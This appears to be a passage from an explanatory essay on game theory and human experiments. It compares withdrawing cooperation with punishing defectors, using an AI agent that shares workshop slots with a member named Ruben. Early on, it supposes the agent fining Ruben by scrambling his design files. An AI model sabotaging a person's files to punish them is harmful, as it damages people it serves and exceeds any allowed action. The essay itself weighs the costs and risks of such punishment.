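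Suppose the agent also fines Ruben 3 points in every later week, perhaps by scrambling his design files. His payoff after defecting falls from 1 to −2, and the threshold falls to 1/(4 + 2), or 1/6. If his δ is below 1/6, neither response deters him. If it is above 1/3, withdrawal deters him without the fine. The fine makes a difference only if his δ is between those values, which corresponds to an expected stay of 1.2 to 1.5 weeks, and a regular member of the workshop expects to stay much longer than that.

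A small reward would work as well as the fine. If the agent gave Ruben half a point's worth of plywood at the end of each week in which he released his spare slots, R would rise to 3.5 and the threshold would again be 1/6. But the workshop would have to supply plywood every week to everyone who cooperated, whereas an agent seldom has to carry out a threat that works.

The protections that Ruben keeps don't weaken the threat much either. Suppose that warnings of fire and injury are worth half a point a week, and that all his payoffs already include them. If an agent withdrew the warnings too, he would get 0.5 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.29.

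### Withdrawing for a week or two

The agent usually doesn't need to withdraw permanently. If it stops yielding for one week and then starts again, Ruben gets 4 and then 1 by defecting, against 3 and 3 by cooperating. Cooperation pays when 3 + 3δ ≥ 4 + δ, so the threshold for δ is 1/2. The threshold falls to about 0.37 with two weeks of withdrawal and about 0.34 with three, which is almost as low as with permanent withdrawal. Later weeks add little because an impatient person gives them little weight and a patient one is already deterred.

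Under the one-week version, Ruben would not gain by defecting every time the agent relents. He would get 4 and 1 in alternate weeks, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 he could get each week by cooperating.

### Somewhere else to go

So far Ruben has had to stay and compete with the agent for slots. If another workshop offers him v points a week, and v is more than 1, he will leave instead. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009), in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options*, show that v then takes the place of P:

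δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − v)

An outside option of 2.5 raises the threshold from 1/3 to 2/3, so Ruben has to expect three weeks of membership instead of one and a half for withdrawal to deter him. If the other workshop offers 3 or more, no δ below 1 is high enough, so withdrawal cannot deter him.

An uncertain outside option can undermine cooperation less than a certain one with the same average. In an example from Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, a player gets 7 by cooperating, 9 by defecting on a cooperator and 1 when both defect, and can leave at any time for 6 a period. At a δ of 0.6, she defects and then leaves. But if she instead gets a new outside offer each period, equally likely to be 4.5 or 7.5, she does very slightly better by cooperating until the higher offer arrives.

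Adding a fine does not help if Ruben can escape it by leaving. To deter him when his outside option is 2.5, the agent would have to fine him at the other workshop. A 3-point fine there would leave him with −0.5 a week and lower the threshold to 2/9. Harsher treatment can therefore add the most when the defector can easily go elsewhere, but it then involves pursuing someone who has already left and no longer takes anything from the agent.

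His outside option may also be to exploit other agents. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) studies players who can leave after any round and whose next partner knows nothing about them. Universal cooperation from the first round is unstable in this setting, because a newcomer can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, collecting the temptation payoff every time. The remedy is a trust-building phase, in which new partners begin by defecting on each other.

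In the workshops, that could mean a probation week in which the agent gives up no slots to a new member. If every workshop had a probation week, Ruben would get 4 for defecting, then 1 during his next probation, then 4 again. A one-week withdrawal would give him the same payoffs, so the threshold is again 1/2. The workshops would not need to share a list of defectors, but honest newcomers would lose a week of favours.

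Being able to leave also helps cooperators. When Graser and colleagues simulated the evolution of strategies over a range of payoffs and break-up rates, average cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave than without it. Cooperators stayed together, so defectors looking for partners mostly found other defectors. Moav, Pascali and Pauzner likewise find in *Cooperation When Surrounded by Exploiters* that an outside option can make cooperation possible even if only a tiny share of the population is patient. So although an outside option weakens the agent's hold over Ruben, it also protects people from partners like him.

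### One-off encounters and last weeks

If Ruben is visiting for a day and will never come back, δ is zero and withdrawal cannot deter him, because the agent has no later favours to withhold. An immediate fine of more than 1 point would work, but so would a deposit. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, by Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), mentions a similar device, a performance bond posted by a worker. If a visitor agrees to leave a deposit worth 1.5 points at the desk and gets it back after releasing his spare slots, defecting earns him 2.5 points instead of 4. He still loses money by defecting, but he has accepted the terms in advance.

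A known final week causes a related problem. In theory, two players who both know when the game ends will defect throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before cannot influence it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This reasoning does not apply to an agent whose software commits it to cooperating until the other player defects. If Ruben has ten weeks left and values them equally, his best plan against that agent is to cooperate for nine weeks and defect in the tenth. That gives him 31 points, compared with 13 if he defects from the first week. The agent loses one week's slots, which it could avoid by not yielding in a member's last week.

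### Defections the agent misses

The agent may not notice every defection. Ruben could book slots in a friend's name, for example, so that the calendar never shows how many he is holding. Let q be the probability that the agent catches him in a week when he defects. His gain is still 1 point, but he now risks losing 2 points in each later week only with probability q, and the threshold for permanent withdrawal becomes

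δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

If the agent catches one defection in four, the threshold is 2/3, and if it catches one in ten, it is 5/6. At 5/6, Ruben would have to expect six weeks of membership for cooperation to be worthwhile. With the 3-point fine, the 2 in the formula becomes a 5, and the thresholds fall to 4/9 and 2/3. A fine therefore makes a difference over a wider range when detection is poor. An agent that catches one defection in ten could get the same effect as the fine by catching two and a half times as many, because raising q from 0.1 to 0.25 also lowers the withdrawal threshold from 5/6 to 2/3.

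Shapiro and Stiglitz analyse the same problem in employment, where dismissal is the withdrawal. In their model a worker who shirks saves effort e and has a chance q of being caught and fired. The wage has to be at least

benefit + e + e(a + b + r)/q

where the benefit is what an unemployed worker receives, a is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs, b is the rate at which people leave their jobs for other reasons, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If a dismissed worker could find an equally good job at once, the threat would be empty and everyone would shirk. Firms therefore pay more than they would otherwise need to, so that workers have something to lose. Likewise, an agent that gives little to cooperators has little to withdraw from defectors.

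Schlicht's reply, *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device* (1985), points out that a fine should be cheaper for the firm. It only has to exceed the worker's gain divided by the probability of detection, so no extra wage is necessary. If the worker gains 1 point and one defection in four is caught, a fine of just over 4 points is enough. Shapiro and Stiglitz worried that a firm could falsely claim a worker had shirked to collect the fine. Schlicht answers that the money could go to an outside body, such as a charity.

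Schlicht nevertheless thinks firms have a reason to prefer dismissal, because workers who behave well to avoid a fine come to see the fine as their reason and lose interest in the work itself, while those who behave well to keep their jobs conclude that the job is worth having. Schlicht draws this conjecture from research on motivation, and the note does not test it on dismissals or fines. If it holds for Ruben, threatening him with fines could increase his gain from defecting, which the fine has to outweigh.

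The table collects the thresholds. It assumes that fines begin the week after a defection and stop if Ruben leaves.

| Situation | Withdrawal | Withdrawal and a 3-point fine |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, every defection caught | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| One week only | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Permanent, outside option of 2.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Permanent, outside option of 3 or more | Never deters | Never deters |
| Permanent, one defection in four caught | 2/3 | 4/9 |
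| Permanent, one defection in ten caught | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| One-off encounter | Never deters | Never deters |

### When the gain is the agent's own yielding

Deterrence matters less in Ruben's case than these calculations suggest, because everything he gains by defecting comes from the agent. He gets 4 points instead of 1 only because the agent keeps giving up its slots. Once it stops, he gains nothing more from defecting, whether or not he is willing to cooperate, and the agent gets 1 point a week instead of 0. This holds even if he has an outside option worth 3 and no threat would have deterred him.

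The agent can also change the order of events. In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, so a defector always benefits for a week before the agent can respond. But if members have to release their spare slots by Monday morning, and the agent answers requests on Monday afternoon, it can yield only to those who have released theirs. Ruben then gets 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he doesn't, so he should cooperate even if he cares nothing about next week.

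Suppose instead that Ruben takes glue and sandpaper from the common store. The agent doesn't supply these, so it can't end his gain by withdrawing its favours. If he takes g points' worth a week and the agent responds by withdrawing slots worth 2 points, he is deterred only when δ ≥ g/2. If he takes 1 point's worth, the threshold is 1/2. If he takes 2 or more, he comes out ahead even after losing every favour. Adding a 3-point fine would lower the threshold to g/5, so it could deter thefts that withdrawal alone would not. But the workshop could also put a lock on the store, which would stop the thefts without harming him.

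### The punishments in the folk theorems

General results on how much cooperation threats can sustain are called folk theorems, because the first version circulated before anyone published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat much like withdrawal. After any deviation, the players return permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the single round. This is a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only their own move, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection. If the players are patient enough, the threat can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for all of them than that equilibrium.

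Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, used a harsher threat. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In their two-player strategy, each player holds the other down in this way for a set number of rounds after a deviation, then both return to cooperation. If either deviates during the punishment, it restarts. This sustains any feasible outcome that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs, a set that can be larger than Friedman's.

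In the prisoner's dilemma, the harsher threat adds nothing. Ruben can always get at least 1 by defecting, so his minimax payoff is 1, and mutual defection already gives him that. *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) uses this game as its example of these two payoffs being equal. The 3-point fine could lower the threshold only because it gave the agent a move that isn't in the original table.

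Withdrawal can take away only what the agent supplies. For Ruben, that is 2 points, the difference between 3 and 1. If the agent supplied less, the threat would be weaker. A fine has no such limit, so it can deter people whom withdrawal cannot, but it can also do much more damage.

Harsh punishment can also hurt the punisher. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, holding a player down to 0 gives the punisher −2 each round. Someone then has to threaten the punisher with a longer punishment for failing to punish, and so on without end. When players discount the future, this chain eventually breaks down because very distant punishments count for almost nothing. Their two-player strategy avoids this by using the same fixed punishment for every deviation. In the workshop, if scrambling Ruben's files took 1 point of effort a week, the agent would be left with 0, no better off than when he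 was exploiting it, whereas withdrawing its slots leaves it with 1.

The agent may be tempted to abandon even withdrawal. Once Ruben has defected, he and the agent would both do better by starting afresh with 3 points each than by carrying on with 1. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a threat may be implausible when the players can renegotiate like this instead of carrying it out. If Ruben expects the agent to forgive him as soon as he asks, threatening to withdraw permanently deters him no more than threatening to withdraw for a few days.

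A considerate agent also has trouble making its threat credible. Manea notes that nobody can give a punisher an incentive to punish an offender with identical payoffs. An agent with a caring coefficient of 0.5 doesn't fully share Ruben's payoffs, but it still prefers giving way to him, so he has no reason to believe its threat. The threat becomes credible only if his defection lowers the coefficient or triggers a fixed rule that the agent follows regardless of its preference.

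### What a wrong judgement costs

Suppose Ana releases her slots every week, but a software fault hides this and the agent mistakes her for a defector. If she stops releasing slots once the agent does, her payoff falls from 3 to 1 under withdrawal, a loss of 2 points a week, and to −2 with the fine, a loss of 5. Until she realises what has happened, she keeps cooperating and gets 0 under withdrawal, so she loses 3 points a week, or 6 with the fine.

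The length of the response matters more than its harshness. At a δ of 0.9, permanent withdrawal lowers the value of Ana's membership by 20 points, and adding a fine raises the loss to 50. A one-week withdrawal lowers it by 2 points and would still deter anyone with a δ above 1/2. If the agent wrongly accuses 5% of its cooperators each week and never forgives, about 40% of them will lose its help within ten weeks.

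Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because people have less reason to cooperate if they may be treated as defectors anyway. If e is the weekly chance of a false accusation, the threshold for permanent withdrawal becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q − 3e)

When one defection in four is caught, an error rate of 5% raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.74. At an error rate of one in six, withdrawal no longer deters anybody. The fine stops working at about one in five, but by then the agent is fining large numbers of innocent people.

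### A rule that measures defection by its value

The workshop table labels one move "cooperate" and the other "defect". Most real tasks have no such labels, since cooperation may require many small actions and may take more than one form. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) presents a rule for these situations called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. "Markov" refers to games in which the current state and the players' actions determine the chances of what happens next.

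Before meeting its partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. It learns the cooperative policy when both copies receive the sum of the two players' rewards, and the safe policy when each receives only its own. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in a trading relationship, the safe policy can simply be to stop trading with the partner.

During the game, amTFT works as follows:

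1. The agent starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by the partner, it estimates how much the partner gained by making that move instead of the cooperative one, assuming that both players cooperate afterwards. This gain is the debit. To estimate it, the agent simulates many continuations from each of the two moves and compares the partner's average total rewards.
3. It adds up the debits and keeps cooperating until the total passes a set tolerance.
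4. It then works out how many periods of the safe policy, k, would make the partner lose more than a chosen multiple, m, of the accumulated debit.
5. It follows the safe policy for k periods, clears the debit and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

The condition for k is

(partner's value if cooperation continues) − (partner's value after k safe periods, then cooperation) > m × debit

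The formula printed in the paper has the two values on the left in the opposite order. That would make the left side negative whenever withdrawal hurts the partner, so no k could satisfy the formula. The order here matches the paper's theorem and proof.

Because the debit is measured in value, harmless differences don't count as defections. If Ruben releases his slots on Tuesday instead of Monday and nobody loses by it, his debit is zero. The tolerance prevents small errors in the estimates from triggering a response, but it also lets a partner cheat a little without one. A larger m deters more strongly but makes each false alarm more harmful.

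Lerer and Peysakhovich's Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the rule works, assuming perfect estimates and no noise. Let d* be the most a partner can gain from a single departure from cooperation. Suppose that, starting from any state, the partner would lose more than d*/δ if play switched permanently from cooperation to the safe policies. Then even a partner who knows exactly how the agent works does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The gain is divided by δ because the loss starts one period later. In the workshop, d* is 1 and Ruben loses 2/(1 − δ) from permanent withdrawal, so the condition is 2/(1 − δ) > 1/δ. This holds when δ is above 1/3, the same threshold as before.

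The theorem also assumes that the safe policy is the partner's best reply when the agent follows it, and that the players agree on how to cooperate and how to divide the gains. People who share a workshop may well disagree about both.

### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the rule in two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five grid collecting coins, each of which is in one player's colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows the average total for the player named in each row.

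| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a selfish player | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A selfish player earned 109 points from a cooperator but only 32 from amTFT. A cooperator earned 65 from amTFT, so defecting against it was worse than cooperating. amTFT could still be exploited, and it lost 14 points against a selfish player because it repeatedly went back to cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that raising m after each withdrawal might help. A cooperator also earned 3 points less with amTFT than with another cooperator, probably because amTFT sometimes withdrew by mistake.

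They compared amTFT with an agent that switched permanently to selfish play as soon as its partner's action differed from the one it expected. Two such agents earned 2 points each, the same as two selfish players, because they had learned slightly different ways of cooperating and each soon mistook the other's cooperation for defection.

The second game was a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players together do best by gently returning the ball forever. Two amTFT agents averaged −2 each, close to the −1 of two cooperators and much better than the −7 of two selfish players. The evidence for deterrence is weaker than in Coins. In the paper's summary figures, amTFT's partner earned 2.5 points more by cooperating than by being selfish, but in the full table of pairings it earned −4 either way.

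A fixed selfish policy may miss ways of cheating that a learner would find. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore paired new, selfish learners with fixed partners in Coins. The learners came to exploit a partner that always cooperated and to grab every coin when paired with a selfish one. When paired with amTFT, they learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more points. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this experiment in Pong because training was unstable.

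The safe policy in Coins, however, is indifference to the partner rather than a withdrawal of help. The agent learned it by counting only its own reward, so it takes its partner's coins whenever it can, regardless of the 2 points the partner loses. Cooperation in this game means leaving the other player's coins alone, so an agent that withdrew help but still avoided harm would play exactly as before, and a selfish partner would keep taking its coins.

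## What experiments with people show

In the calculations so far, Ruben works out which choice earns him the most and makes it. A real member might resent a fine enough to retaliate, or keep defecting out of habit when cooperation would earn him more. Economists and psychologists study such reactions by giving people small sums of money and letting them choose how to treat a partner who lets them down.

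Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) distinguish punishing an uncooperative partner from rejecting one. A punisher imposes a cost on the partner to change their behaviour, while someone who rejects a partner withdraws help by leaving them for a more cooperative one. Most experiments on punishment use what researchers call costly punishment, in which the punisher also pays, typically 1 unit to take 3 or 4 from the other player.

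### Leaving or punishing a partner

Barclay and Raihani compared the two responses in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016). People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could sometimes switch partners and sometimes had to stay. They cooperated more when they could leave a bad partner. Punishing defectors did not make them more cooperative afterwards.

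The option to leave can raise cooperation by making would-be defectors afraid of losing a partner, and by letting cooperators find one another, as they did in Graser's simulations. The workshop agent can give Ana the slots it used to give Ruben, though it can't replace him.

Punishers also risk losing their partners. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, Arai and colleagues (2022) studied 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Participants who thought others could easily find new partners returned more favours and punished less. This was sensible, because participants who had the choice preferred to stay with partners who had reciprocated and to leave those who had punished them. This supports the earlier point that Ruben can escape a fine by leaving.

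In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues made a stronger case against punishment, though their results are more mixed than the title suggests. They had 104 Boston-area students play in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in another. A player who defected took 1 unit from the partner. In half the sessions, players could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

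The punishment option raised cooperation from 21.2% of moves to 52.4% in the version with the smaller gift, and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the other. But it did not significantly change average earnings, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. The players who punished most tended to earn least, and in the small-gift version the five highest earners never punished anyone. High earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, much like tit-for-tat.

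This is a correlation, so people who punished may have earned less for some other reason. Bad luck with partners is unlikely to be the reason, because Dreber and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at what players did immediately after a partner defected.

In the sessions without punishment, the chance of another round was 3/4. This was above the thresholds the formula gives for permanent withdrawal, 2/3 and 1/2 in the two versions, so the threat of withdrawal could have sustained cooperation. Most moves were still defections, which shows that meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. The players were anonymous and could not tell each other how they would respond, whereas the workshop agent can announce its rule to every member.

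Defecting in this game also takes money from the partner, in addition to withdrawing help. In the version with the larger gift, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 4 units, of which 3 are the withheld gift and 1 is money taken. The winners therefore did impose small costs on their partners, but they gained money by doing so instead of paying for it.

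Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, gave players a more direct way to withdraw. In each of 50 rounds, the 120 players could cooperate, defect or sit out. Afterwards they could pay 1 unit to punish their partner. A "weak" player's punishment took 1 unit from the partner and a "strong" player's took 4. Bone and colleagues expected punishment to work best when a strong player punished a weak one, because the weak player would not dare to retaliate.

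The table shows how often players who had just defected on a cooperating partner switched to cooperation in the next round.

| Target and punisher | Switched if not punished | Switched if punished |
|---|---|---|
| Weak target, any punisher | 43% | 35% |
| Strong target, weak punisher | 59% | 61% |
| Strong target, strong punisher | 71% | 22% |

Punishment never helped, and between two strong players it did a lot of damage. The partner's earlier move in the round mattered much more. Defectors switched to cooperation 48% of the time after the partner had cooperated, but 10% of the time after the partner had defected. Punishment may have failed because players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a player who was already going to cooperate couldn't respond by giving more. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), the same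 researchers let players choose how much to give, but punishment from strong players still didn't raise cooperation.

These results also suggest a problem with withdrawal. When a player sat out a round, the defecting partner seemed to become less likely to switch to cooperation. Sitting out protects a player from further losses, but it may not win the partner back. Bone and colleagues measured how people behaved after they had defected, not whether the prospect of withdrawal had kept others from defecting. An agent that wants Ruben to cooperate again probably has to offer him another chance at some point.

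In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), each of 60 German students played 60 rounds with a computer program. Half of them faced a "generous" program, which began by cooperating and continued as long as the student did. After a defection by the student, it usually withdrew cooperation but occasionally forgave. If the student had defected while it cooperated, it cooperated in the next round with a probability of only 8% or 18%, depending on the version. If both had defected, the probability was 15% or 36%. Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten.

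The other students faced an "extortionate" program, which never cooperated first and sometimes defected even after both sides had cooperated. These students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, but they cooperated only 34% of the time overall, against 68% with the generous programs. Each time they refused to cooperate, they gave up some money and reduced the program's earnings by more than twice as much. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

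This is useful evidence for a forgiving form of withdrawal, but no program in the experiment punished anyone, so we can't compare withdrawal with punishment. The experiment also shows that people can lose out by withdrawing cooperation, and that they will accept the loss when a partner repeatedly takes more than a fair share.

### What people do outside the laboratory

Players in laboratory experiments are usually protected from one another, but someone who objects to bad behaviour on a railway platform might get shouted at or hit. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach ran two experiments in Cologne's two largest stations to see what people do there.

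*The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* (NYU Abu Dhabi, 2014) describes the earlier experiment, in which hired drama students dropped litter, told off litterers or only dropped an armful of books near a passenger. Passengers helped litterers pick up their books much less often than they helped the other students. Students who had told off a litterer received no more help than those who had only dropped books, so passengers did not reward them for enforcing the rule.

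In the later experiment, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed 404 passengers standing alone. An actor threw either a coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish onto the platform, and in about half the cases she then dropped her books. The share of passengers who objected to the litter was 19.8% when she didn't drop her books, but only 9.4% when she did and passengers could show their disapproval by leaving her to pick them up. They helped her in 13.0% of cases after the cup and 11.8% after the bag, compared with 42.9% in the earlier experiment for someone who hadn't littered.

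Passengers were also no more likely to object to the bag than to the cup, although people surveyed in the stations considered the bag worse. Of the respondents who said that the litter would bother them but they wouldn't object, 54% cited fear of retaliation for the cup and 67% for the bag. Fear doesn't explain why passengers withheld help equally often in both cases. Most respondents who would refuse to help one litterer would refuse to help both, which suggests that they regarded even a small offence as sufficient reason to refuse.

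Because the litterers were actors, the experiment didn't test whether refusing to help people makes them stop littering. It does suggest that people use withdrawal as an all-or-nothing response. An agent that copied them would treat a member who forgot to release one slot the same as one who had hoarded slots for months. Software can do better, for instance by adding up the value of each defection, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule does.

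Ruben and the agent deal with each other every week, unlike strangers on a platform, who will probably never meet again. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) studied behaviour among family, friends and colleagues as well as strangers. Over two weeks, 257 Dutch participants reported 1,507 acts they considered wrong. In the daily reports, they had told someone else about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. They could do more than one of these.

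Participants confronted people more often when they were the victims themselves, had more power than the offender or valued the offender highly. They were more likely to gossip about or avoid people who had done something seriously wrong or had more power than the participant. Molho and colleagues think people weigh the benefit of changing someone's behaviour against the risk of retaliation.

"Confronting" someone could mean only telling them what they had done. This withdraws no help and imposes little cost, and the payoff tables in the last section don't include it. But it may be enough if Ruben doesn't know that members should release their spare slots. Gossip could harm him much more, especially if the agent passed his name to other workshops.

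People may also judge a partner differently when deciding whether to punish than when deciding whether to leave. In *To Punish or to Leave* (2015), Martin and Cushman used a game in which one player chose how to divide some money, but chance could turn a fair choice into a selfish division. The other player's response depended more on the result when they could punish or reward, and more on the first player's intention when they could only stay or switch partners. A designer who models an agent's punishments on human behaviour may therefore build in a tendency to punish accidents. The agent would do better to consider what the other person intended in both cases.

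### Why groups may need punishment

Most of these comparisons involve pairs, but the best-known evidence for punishment comes from groups. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Everyone earns more if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

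In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Players initially contributed slightly over half of their money without punishment and close to 60% with it. The difference grew over the following rounds, as contributions fell without punishment and rose with it. Players punished others even when the computer put them in a new group each round, so they couldn't expect to benefit personally from the target's better behaviour.

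*When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) explains why groups may need punishment when pairs do not. If one member of a pair stops cooperating, only the other member suffers. In a group, reducing your contribution to get back at one free rider also hurts everyone who has done their part, whereas punishment affects only its target. Suppose three people play, and the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. If one player withholds 1 unit to get back at a free rider, the free rider and the third player each lose 0.67, even if the third player contributed everything.

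Roberts also argues that punishers may profit from punishing. In the same three-person game, contributing 1 unit has a net cost of 0.33, because 0.67 comes back from the pot. Suppose a punisher pays 1 unit to take 3 units from a free rider, who responds by making extra contributions with a total net cost of 3 units. The free rider would make nine contributions of 1 unit, and the punisher would receive 0.67 from each, or 6 units in total. Even if retaliation meant that each player lost only 1 unit, the punisher would get 2 units back.

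That calculation assumes that the free rider responds to punishment by contributing more, that enough rounds remain, and that contributions are not already near their maximum. Defectors in Bone's pairs did not contribute more after being punished. In groups, punishment often raises contributions, but the benefit may take a long time to exceed the losses. Roberts notes that punishment reduced both individual and group earnings in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, while later experiments with more rounds showed that it could raise group earnings.

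*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt, 2009) compared groups in which nobody, everybody or only one person could punish. A single punisher raised contributions as much as allowing everybody to punish did, and the group earned more. If a workshop depended on voluntary payments into a common pot, this would be a reason to consider letting its agent alone impose fines. The experiment did not let the punisher withhold a favour from the free rider instead.

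### Withholding help from one person in a group

Roberts's objection applies when a group member can withhold only contributions to the common pot. In the workshop, for example, the agent might refuse to replace the extractor fan's filter because Ruben hadn't paid his share. But people who share a common pot usually also do each other favours, and they can stop doing these for one person. The agent can keep replacing the filter but stop giving Ruben its slots.

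Panchanathan and Boyd modeled this mathematically in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a collective project. Then, over many periods, a member falls into need and the others can help. Members who follow the "shunner" strategy contribute to the project, then help people in good standing but refuse those who did not contribute. Contributing leaves a member better off if the help they could expect to lose by free riding is worth more than their contribution.

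Withholding help from free riders avoids a problem with costly punishment. Everyone in a group benefits when someone else punishes a free rider, so each member is tempted to leave the punishing to others, which makes those who do so second-order free riders. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, a person who refuses to help a free rider keeps what they would have given, so no one has to make a sacrifice to enforce the rule.

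In *Human cooperation* (2005), Fowler objected that the model left out second-order free riders, who accept aid without giving any. The natural answer is to apply the same rule to them. If refusing someone in good standing damages a person's own standing, people who never help will soon get no help. But this works only if others can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The economic historian Avner Greif described a group of eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated any of them, and who did not blame anyone for cheating a known cheat. To follow these rules, the traders had to know who had cheated whom, and in what order.

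*Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) separated helping, withholding help and hurting more clearly than most experiments. In each of 100 rounds, a computer paired 140 people at random and made one person in each pair the donor. The donor saw how the recipient had recently behaved as a donor, and could then pay 200 units to give them 250, pay 50 to hurt them, or do nothing. Hurting took 250 units from the recipient in some groups, but in others it took nothing and was only a gesture.

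Donors helped in 60.0% of cases when punishment was only symbolic and 61.2% when it did real damage, so the threat of damage didn't make people noticeably more generous. When a recipient had been unhelpful, donors more often did nothing than punished them. Punishment was rare, but it had a large effect on who earned the most. The table gives average earnings per round for each strategy.

| Strategy | Punishment is only a gesture | Punishment does damage |
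|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Helps just enough to keep a good record | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Helps those with a record of helping, does nothing for others | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Always helps | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Helps those with a record of helping, hurts others | Nobody did this | −5.4 |

When people could only withhold help, those who never helped earned the most. When they could harm others, they did so in only 3.4% of cases, but this was enough to put the people who rewarded helpfulness ahead. If players copied whoever was doing well, punishment might eventually preserve cooperation that withholding help alone would not. This is good evidence for keeping some punishment in reserve.

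This evidence isn't conclusive, however. The difference in earnings between defectors and rewarders in the harmful version fell slightly short of conventional statistical significance. Helping also cost the donor four-fifths of what it gave the recipient, so people who helped each other gained little compared with people who helped no one. The people who did the punishing earned much less than they would have by doing nothing.

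Rockenbach and Milinski also found that the two responses can work together. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes their experiment, in which players could choose between groups with different rules. Contributions to the common pot were highest in groups where players could both punish and build a reputation, which affected whether others would help them, and more and more players moved to those groups. Players there punished about two-thirds less than players who had only punishment available, but they were harsher when they did punish free riders.

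Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016), in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, ran cooperation games among the Teop, a small-scale society in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea. Cooperation rose when people could punish each other, when their public image was at stake, and when both were true, but average earnings rose only when public image was at stake and nobody could punish.

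A group can also exclude a free rider. In a 2005 experiment, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman let players in a public goods game vote to expel members. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had. But expelled players continued in a separate group where they received less money at the start of each round, so expulsion imposed a cost as well as ending the others' cooperation. The experiment doesn't show which of the two made the threat effective. Banning Ruben from the workshop would also combine them, because he would lose both the agent's favours and the use of a cutter that his membership pays for.

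Wang, Suri and Watts, in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (2012), tested exclusion without a vote. Groups of 24 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with several partners at once and could propose new links or delete existing ones. Being able to change partners raised both cooperation and average earnings. With the usual payoffs, players rarely cut off a partner who defected, and mostly just avoided forming links with known defectors. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cutting a link made more sense, players cut off defectors, and cooperation came close to 100%. These results suggest that targeted withdrawal can be very effective in groups, but people have to be willing to use it, and they may earn more by keeping a poor partner than by having none.

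### Retaliation, punished cooperators and paid punishers

Punishing one person avoids hurting the rest of the group only if the punisher picks the right target and the target accepts the punishment. In Bone's experiment, a strong punishment took four times as much from the target as from the punisher. Defectors who received one retaliated against a cooperating partner in 21% to 24% of cases, but they never retaliated against a weak punisher. Bone and colleagues suggest that a punishment that leaves the punisher ahead may look like an attempt to win rather than to enforce a rule.

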